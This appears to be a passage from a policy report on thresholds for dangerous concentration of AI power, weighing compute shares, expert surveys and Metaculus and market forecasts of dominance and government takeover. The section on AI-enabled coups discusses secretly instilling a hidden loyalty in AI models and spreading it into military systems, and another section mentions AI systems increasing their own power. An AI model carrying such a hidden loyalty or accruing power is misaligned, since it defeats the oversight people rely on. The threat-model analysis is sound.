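| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 3% |

A regulator tracking compute would think the leader was pulling ahead, while one tracking performance on the task would think the follower had nearly caught up. If the task is writing malicious code, the second regulator is closer to the truth. If the task is stopping 1,000 warheads, the remaining gap still matters, because the follower lets about 30 through and the leader lets through one.

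Majority lines have a different justification. If the danger is domination, there is good reason to choose 50% over 45% or 60%, because an actor with more than half outweighs all its rivals combined.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that an actor could do serious damage with a much smaller share. It compares countries that host AI data centres to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and says that even a single-digit share of the world's supply would probably be enough if its hosts could credibly switch it off. The comparison may overstate the hosts' power while compute is growing so fast. If the stock triples every year, the world replaces a lost 5% in under three weeks, though customers who relied on those data centres would suffer for longer.

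Other numbers are conventions, chosen because some number was needed. US officials raised their threshold for a highly concentrated market and later restored it. Markets do not change abruptly at either figure.

| Line | Justification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of compute | Outweighs all rivals combined | Assumes equal software and united rivals |
| Half of world output | Outweighs all rivals combined | Assumes the leader can manage without trade |
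| Sole automated research | Abrupt change, if *r* is above 1 | Nobody can yet measure *r* for automated researchers |
| Decisive capability lead | Abrupt change for each weapon or defence | The holder may not know until it attacks |
| Independence from human cooperation | Abrupt change once nobody's refusal matters | Partial automation may already be dangerous |
| Critical capability | Partly abrupt change, partly convention | Followers reach the same level later |
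| Competition law's shares, 10^25 training operations, profits of 1% of world output | Convention | Another number would often do as well |

### Does the danger rise by degrees?

Some writers doubt that control of AI becomes dangerous at any single point. A LessWrong post mapping the problem, from the group EuroSafeAI, leaves its definitions of advanced AI vague because its author expects power to concentrate along a continuum as AI improves. The author divides power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, following the sociologist Michael Mann, and notes that they are surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. An actor could similarly be far ahead in one kind of power and weak in the others, and a single number would not show this.

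The closest thing to a line in the post is the point where capital becomes a "gross substitute" for labour. Beyond that point, adding machines lowers workers' share of income instead of raising it, though workers would lose their bargaining power gradually.

RAND's study of economic dominance, which examines whether a leader's advantages reinforce themselves, recommends that governments monitor "regime transitions rather than just capability milestones". Governments would track how fast the leader deploys AI, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use.

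The size of a lead can be misleading because, in RAND's equations, the same lead can shrink or grow. With *a* and *b* at −0.2, the follower catches up when the feedback between technology and deployment is weak (β = ρ = 0.1), and the leader pulls further ahead when it is strong (β = ρ = 0.3). The table gives the technology gap, measured in logarithms and set to 1 at the start, for a leader that starts with better technology but has not deployed it more widely than the follower.

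| Years | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.36 |

Even with strong feedback, where the leader eventually gains a runaway lead, the technology gap shrinks for more than two and a half years. After one year, an official who looked only at technology would see much the same thing whether feedback was weak or strong. Adding the deployment gap would show the total falling to 0.90 with weak feedback and rising to 1.11 with strong feedback. RAND similarly concludes from DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that appeared to match leading American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, that efficiency can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

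But a regime also has a boundary, and the boundary of RAND's regime depends on the strength of feedbacks that nobody can observe directly. RAND also needed ordinary numerical markers to run its simulations, such as the 100-fold income gap.

### Why use a trigger anyway?

Even if the danger rises gradually, governments still have to decide when to act. If an owner's share of compute rises from 10% to 50% one percentage point at a time, each of the forty steps looks too small to justify a confrontation. Agreeing on a number in advance settles when to act before anyone knows whom it will affect. It also lets companies know what to expect and lets a court check whether the threshold has been crossed.

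*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes thresholds for pausing AI development, offers another reason to prefer a crude number. Tests of dangerous capabilities can miss failures that testers didn't think to look for. Compute is an indirect measure of risk, but a limit on it doesn't require anyone to foresee those failures. The paper suggests that an expert panel should adjust the limit as algorithms improve, using capability tests as a guide.

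This reasoning transfers fairly well from models to owners. Nobody can list every way a dominant actor might abuse its position, but a limit on shares would apply whatever form the abuse took. It would also apply to owners who never intended any abuse, so exceeding it is a better reason to scrutinize an actor than to punish one.

### What did the Oxford survey find?

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI thresholds comes from a paper by Schuett and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Between August and October 2024, they held a public consultation with 45 participants and surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they invited. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

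| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
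| AI companies should set them now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

OpenAI and Anthropic currently define their own capability levels and judge whether their models have reached them, which is close to the option the experts liked least. The experts preferred panels that would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people.

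The experts agreed much less on how to justify a threshold. They favoured basing capability thresholds on threat models, which describe step by step how harm could occur (1.05). As bases for thresholds that state an acceptable level of risk, expert opinion, standards from other dangerous industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, while the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, scored −0.02. The experts were also evenly split on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (an average of exactly 0).

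Respondents outside the private sector generally supported using training compute to pick out systems for closer examination (0.79), while those in the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17). Companies would have to bear the cost of that examination.

The experts judged thresholds for AI systems rather than for the people who own them. Schuett and colleagues reproduce five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. One is that no AI system should unduly increase its own power, but none mentions a person or company using AI to do so. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about limits on concentration.

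Even so, its results show that the experts wanted thresholds that are both justified and verifiable, but few of the lines in the table are both. Outsiders can check lines based on chip counts or estimated output, but those lines are justified only under strong assumptions. Lines based on automated research or a decisive lead mark real, abrupt changes, but those changes happen inside laboratories and armies that have reasons to hide them.

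### False alarms, missed alarms and gaming

How early to act depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of acting against a harmless actor, M the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the actor is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when *p*M is greater than (1 − *p*)F, which means when

*p* > F ÷ (F + M).

If failing to act against a dangerous actor does 1,000 units of harm and needlessly requiring reports does 1, a government should require reports from any actor with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If needlessly breaking up a company does 100 units of harm, the chance must be above about 9% to justify a break-up. The same evidence can therefore justify requiring reports without justifying a break-up.

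Most alarms will be false if dangerous actors are rare. Suppose 200 actors reach some level of AI power and two of them would abuse it. A threshold that catches both and wrongly flags 10% of the others would produce about 22 alarms, about 20 of them false. That many false alarms is tolerable if an alarm leads to an audit, but not if it leads to the seizure of a company's chips.

A regulator who acted whenever an actor crossed any line in the first table would act against four of the five actors. Requiring an actor to cross two lines would spare Nvidia and still catch the small laboratory, but it would also catch the United States as it is today, with its companies competing against one another, which is probably a false alarm.

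RAND recognises that governments could overreact to a temporary lead or miss one that is becoming permanent. It wants them to prepare responses in advance because the time to act may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle. It also prefers early action to forceful action, which is a reason to accept more false alarms while the response can still be mild.

The risk of gaming is a consideration on the other side, because companies study any published number. Schuett and colleagues' respondents largely agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (1.20). They were more worried that AI companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

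Ownership of compute would be easy to obscure. Epoch AI notes that outside investors and data centre developers jointly own some of the chips it credits to AI companies, often through specially created companies. An owner near a cap could deliberately use such arrangements to hide how much it owns. A laboratory could avoid the research line by keeping a few human researchers whose work it no longer needed.

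A regulator could make it less rewarding to game a limit by starting to monitor owners well below the level at which it would intervene. An owner who stops at 49% to avoid a limit at 50% keeps nearly all the power that the limit was meant to prevent. If detailed reporting begins at 10%, the same owner can avoid it only by giving up about four fifths of its chips.

### Does accountability matter more than size?

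A line based on size doesn't measure whether anyone can hold the actor accountable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. The paper also doesn't treat wide distribution as automatically safe, since powerful AI in many hands may be hard to monitor. Outcomes depend on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and who has authority in practice.

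This view explains the difference between the two American cases better than the majority line. Before the president takes command, a laboratory can refuse an order or sue the government, and it can lose customers to rivals. Afterwards, Congress and the courts would be the main checks left, and neither controls the laboratories' daily work.

But size affects how long accountability lasts. The LessWrong post recommends keeping rivals strong enough to push back and keeping people necessary to the most important institutions, and neither is possible once one actor has nearly all the AI. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra find large economies of scale in building general-purpose AI models, which may concentrate the market further. They discuss how that could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. An actor that is accountable today could therefore become large enough to remove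 the people who hold it to account. A company with a small share and no oversight is a more immediate worry only if its AI is already powerful.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether democracies should seek a large lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think they should, because AI could free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on skilled workers and loyal soldiers, and because governments that punish bad news are more likely to cause accidents. They also argue that a close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety, while a clear lead would leave more room for oversight. They propose a loose, informal network of partners and say that democracies "do not need a monopoly on AI" but must stay ahead.

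Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that power is not safe just because its holders mean well, since "good intentions are not a governance system". He thinks the incentives of a few organisations and people are concentrating AI without anyone planning it. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities that made many of the founding discoveries have almost no access to compute on that scale. He wants progress to come from broad participation, as in democracy and open science.

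Konwinski's objection is stronger against a company or a single government than against a coalition whose citizens can vote their leaders out. But a democratic coalition would answer only to its own voters, and by 80,000 Hours's count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If the coalition gained a permanent lead and used it to disempower those people, the result would meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, even if every member remained a working democracy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues could reply that those people would fare worse if an authoritarian state led instead, but they give no figure for how much of a lead would be enough or too much.

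## Will any single actor cross one of these lines by the early 2030s?

Forecasters have estimated the chances for some of the proposed lines, and most think a single company is unlikely to cross any of these by the early 2030s. They see a higher chance, about 20% to 40%, that the US government will take control of an AI company this decade, though that alone would not put the government over any of the lines.

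Most of the figures below come from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates of probabilities and dates into one forecast per question. Volunteers can revise their estimates at any time, so each figure holds only for the day someone saved the page. The saved pages show each headline question but not the detailed rule Metaculus will use to settle it. That omission matters most when the wording is vague. Someone who takes "dominate the world economy" to mean producing half of world output should give a much lower probability than someone who takes it to mean earning more than any other company.

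### Will one organisation hold most of the compute?

In November 2025, 85 Metaculus forecasters predicted that the largest holder's share of compute would be 25.4% on 1 January 2028, barely more than the quarter Google holds now. Dean expects the share held by the companies that build the most advanced AI to grow faster. He projects that the two or three largest will each have 15 to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10% when he made the forecast in 2025. Three companies with 20% each would together hold a majority, but none would be close to a majority alone.

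Reaching half soon afterwards would take exceptionally heavy buying. Suppose an organisation has 25% of the world's stock of chips at the start of 2028, the stock doubles every year and nobody retires old chips. To hold half by the start of 2031, the organisation would have to buy 54% of all new chips for three years. That is about twice Google's present share of the stock.

Forecasters expect the United States as a whole to keep its majority of the world's AI computing performance. On 4 June 2026, a Metaculus forecast from 78 people put the US share at 62.8% on 1 January 2028 (listed among the related forecasts beside *US restricts compute before 2026?*). Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025 was about 75%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest a slow decline that leaves the country above one half.

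### How long a lead do forecasters expect?

The June list also has a forecast of the American lead in AI, presumably over China, on 1 January 2027. The 49 people who answered gave it about two months on each of three measures:

- 1.97 months on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks
- 2.31 months on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems
- 1.85 months on a top benchmark of general capabilities

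Two months is about half the shortest lead in Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, and he later withdrew the argument behind that range. A two-month lead could still matter if the leader had just automated its research. If the leader's software took a month to double for the first time and *r* was 1.5, it would be about five times as good as its rival's when the rival automated its own research two months later. If *r* was 1, it would be four times as good. Such forecasts also leave out models that laboratories have not released.

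### When might AI automate AI research?

Estimates of when research will be automated range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions to test the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI agents begin automating AI research in 2027, a much easier milestone than automating all of it.

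Metaculus also asked when AI systems could develop AI software. Its forecasters expected 10 April 2027 if the United States did not restrict compute before 2026, and 13 July 2028 if it did. The United States did not restrict compute by then, so Metaculus annulled the second forecast. The 15-month gap is one of the few estimates of how much a limit on compute would slow automated research, but only 12 people took part.

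OpenAI's *Research acceleration* post gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Ambitious targets help companies raise money and hire staff, so the date is better evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do than of when it will succeed.

Forecasts for general AI are a rough guide to when full automation might arrive. The Metaculus page of 26 October 2026 gives these estimates.

| Question | Median | Range shown | Forecasters |
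|---|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI system | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI system | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |
| Time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | 28 months | 8 to 117 months | 357 |

Three months earlier, the median forecast for the first general system was October 2032. The shift of almost two years in one summer may be a sensible response to new evidence, but a regulator could not plan around the forecast's exact date.

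Expert panels expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research well before meeting that standard, so a 2050 date for AGI is compatible with automated research arriving much earlier.

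None of these forecasters estimated whether one actor would have automated research to itself, which is what the line requires.

### Could one company dominate the economy or field an army?

In July 2024, Metaculus opened *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Forecasters assume that AGI does not cause human extinction unless a question states otherwise. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate* concerns the world economy, and *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) concerns armed force.

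| Five years after AGI | Date of copy | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company dominates the world economy | 30 October 2024 | 32 | 7% |
| The same | December 2024 | 54 | 7% |
| The same | 4 July 2025 | 58 | 3% |
| The same | 9 November 2025 | About 70 | 6% |
| An AI company is a military power | January 2025 | 55 | 10% |
| The same | 9 November 2025 | 59 | 6% |

The economic forecast halved and then doubled within a year, but the group is so small that a few people changing their minds could cause this. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In July 2025, Metaculus displayed a range of 1% to 14%. In the first copy, the mean was 14.1%, twice the median, so the higher half of the forecasts must have averaged at least 21%.

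The five-year delay also pushes these questions past the early 2030s. If the first general AI system arrives in November 2030, the five years end in November 2035. For the five years to end before the end of 2033, AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2028. If the chance of that is 30%, and the chance that a company is dominant five years later is 6%, the overall chance is less than 2%. The true figure could be higher, because an early AGI would probably mean faster progress and a larger lead for whoever had it.

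In the October 2026 copy, the median forecast of 35 people for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. If the world economy grew at that rate for five years while one country raised its share from 25% to 50%, that country would have to grow by more than 23% a year, and the rest of the world's output would shrink by nearly 5% in total. At 11.6% a year, the top of the displayed range, the rest of the world could still grow by about 3% a year while the leader reached half. Forecasters who expect ordinary prosperity to continue elsewhere are therefore implicitly predicting that no country will reach half of world output in that time, unless growth is much faster than they expect.

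The other forecast is a 1% chance that a company will have activated an AI windfall clause, a promise to give away extreme profits. This is weak evidence that profits will stay below 1% of world output, because a company must sign a clause before it can activate one. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), 121 forecasters gave only a 1% chance that a major AI company would sign one by 2025, and none did.

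One forecast about jobs bears on whether a ruler could do without human cooperation. The median forecast of 28 people was that 39.7% of Americans would have a job five years after AGI, compared with nearly 60% today. At that level, an American ruler would probably still depend on many workers, although the forecast doesn't cover whether soldiers and officials would be among them. The displayed range, 17.7% to 55.6%, runs from a drastic drop in employment to a mild one.

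### Will a government take control?

Forecasts of state control are higher and cover a nearer date. On 18 November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of a company or project before 2029. By 4 June 2026, the forecast was 23%, with 111 forecasters.

Traders on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events, give higher odds, but for a deadline a year later. The contract pays out if the US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 1 January 2030. Its price implied a 37% chance on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and 40% in June, according to Octagon AI, another site that follows such markets.

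The extra year explains only part of the difference. If the annual risk implied by the June forecast on Metaculus stayed constant, a 23% chance by the end of 2028 would become about 30% by the end of 2029. The rest may come from different rules or from a thin market. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each paying $1 to whoever was right. In April the price fell nine percentage points and recovered two days later for no obvious reason.

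The Kalshi rule also requires much less control than a danger line would, since the takeover of a ten-person start-up would count. Even control of all five leading laboratories would give the government only about 38% of the world's compute. A minority shareholding would probably not count under the rule, although politicians were discussing such stakes in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders to collect shares in AI companies through a tax. It also quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warning that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories.

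A government could also lead AI development without taking over a company. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney report a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants studied the government's role in earlier inventions, such as the atomic bomb and the computer, and discussed the question before making their estimates. Assuming that AIR-10, the report's term for a specified level of advanced AI, would first appear in the United States by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it first.

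| Form of the government project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium led by the government | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A nationalised private company | 4% |
| A private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Only the last two rows, 7% in total, involve the government taking over or compelling a company. The participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government did lead, which comes to about 16% overall. These estimates are imprecise. The policy experts averaged 40% and the professional forecasters 28%, and the average participant's 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

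Metaculus forecasters think the first AGI is more likely to come from a company than from a government project. In October 2026, 97 of them gave an 11% chance that the group that builds it would be part of a government project, and 129 gave an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit company. Yet the median forecast from 91 people was that a project to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programme would launch in February 2028. These forecasts are compatible if such a project starts late, fails to overtake the companies, or mostly pays them to do the work. In the last case, the state could have great influence over the first AGI even though a company built it.

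### How likely is an AI-enabled seizure of power?

The forecasts above concern conditions that might make a seizure of power possible. In an AXRP interview, Davidson estimated the chance of a seizure itself, putting an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, though he called the number "very made up". He thinks it likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their chief executives will use it to gain some extra influence. He is much less sure that one of them would attempt something as serious as a secret loyalty, or that it would work.

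Davidson expects the military to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, designed by different contractors and possibly reviewed by people looking for foreign sabotage. Someone who had secretly made a general-purpose model loyal would still have to spread that loyalty to all of them. He suggested treating the doubtful parts as two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether to add together the routes through a company and through the head of state. If each route had an independent 16% chance, counting both would raise the total to 29% without any new evidence.

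He considers the risk much higher in countries such as China and Russia, where the ruler already has most of the necessary power. In those countries, AI might entrench the existing regime instead of bringing a new one to power.

Introducing the podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution puts Davidson's estimate of the risk at about 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. Spread evenly, that comes to about 3% by the end of 2033. But the host adds that Davidson expects the risk to be concentrated in the period when AI is extremely powerful and institutions have not yet adapted. If general AI arrives around 2030, that period would include the early 2030s, and 3% would be too low.

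A much larger group of experts has given a higher probability for a broader danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated an 18% chance (95% interval roughly 12 to 25%) that the centralisation of power through AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Their estimate stayed above 10% even for a scenario with practical precautions.

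The 18% is an estimated chance of catastrophe, which includes harms other than a takeover. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. An abusive monopoly could cause $100 billion of damage, less than 0.1% of a year's world output, without disempowering anyone. The experts also gave all 24 risks in the survey more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, so they may have used a fairly low threshold. Their ranking, which placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks, is more informative.

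### How many leaders will there be?

Most of the lines concern one actor that outmatches everyone else, so the number of actors at the frontier matters as much as any one actor's size. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 from people with knowledge of foreign policy, security or AI. Respondents used a slider to estimate how many actors could build frontier AI in 2035, from 0 for two or three to 100 for dozens.

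On this scale, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe few respondents' views. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether more compute will keep producing better AI, or about what diffusion means. Someone who expects ten frontier developers might reasonably have chosen either side of the scale.

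Among respondents aged 35 and older, the share expecting concentration fell with age, from 61% of those aged 35 to 49 to 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. Without the oldest group, about 57% of respondents would have expected concentration, reversing the overall majority. CFR recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, and 84% of respondents who gave a location were in North America. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. The split is therefore good evidence that informed people disagree, but not of which outcome is more likely.

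An earlier forecasting workshop suggests that policy could change the number of leaders. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, held the two-day event in 2023 with about 20 forecasters and experts. They gave a 51% or a 68% chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront in 2030, depending on American hardware policy. An actor counted if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used to train the first transformative AI. This definition is generous, because such an actor might be far behind the leader in capability. On average, only five or six people forecast each question, and the organisers warned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

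More than 60% of CFR's respondents thought that a serious AI accident or the nationalisation of a frontier laboratory would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% thought that a major open release of a frontier model would spread them. 43% expected a binding international treaty to increase concentration, perhaps because they had in mind nuclear arms control, which limits how many states have the weapons. An agreement soon looks unlikely. In June 2026, 144 people on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

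Even the concentrated end of CFR's slider means two or three leaders, not necessarily able to overpower one another. *The future of AI*, a set of fictional scenarios from the think tank CFG, describes two possibilities. In one, a leading company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire away its researchers, and a competitor matches its system within four months. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. Those firms would cross a line together if they coordinated, for example by agreeing to withhold their models from a country that tried to regulate them.
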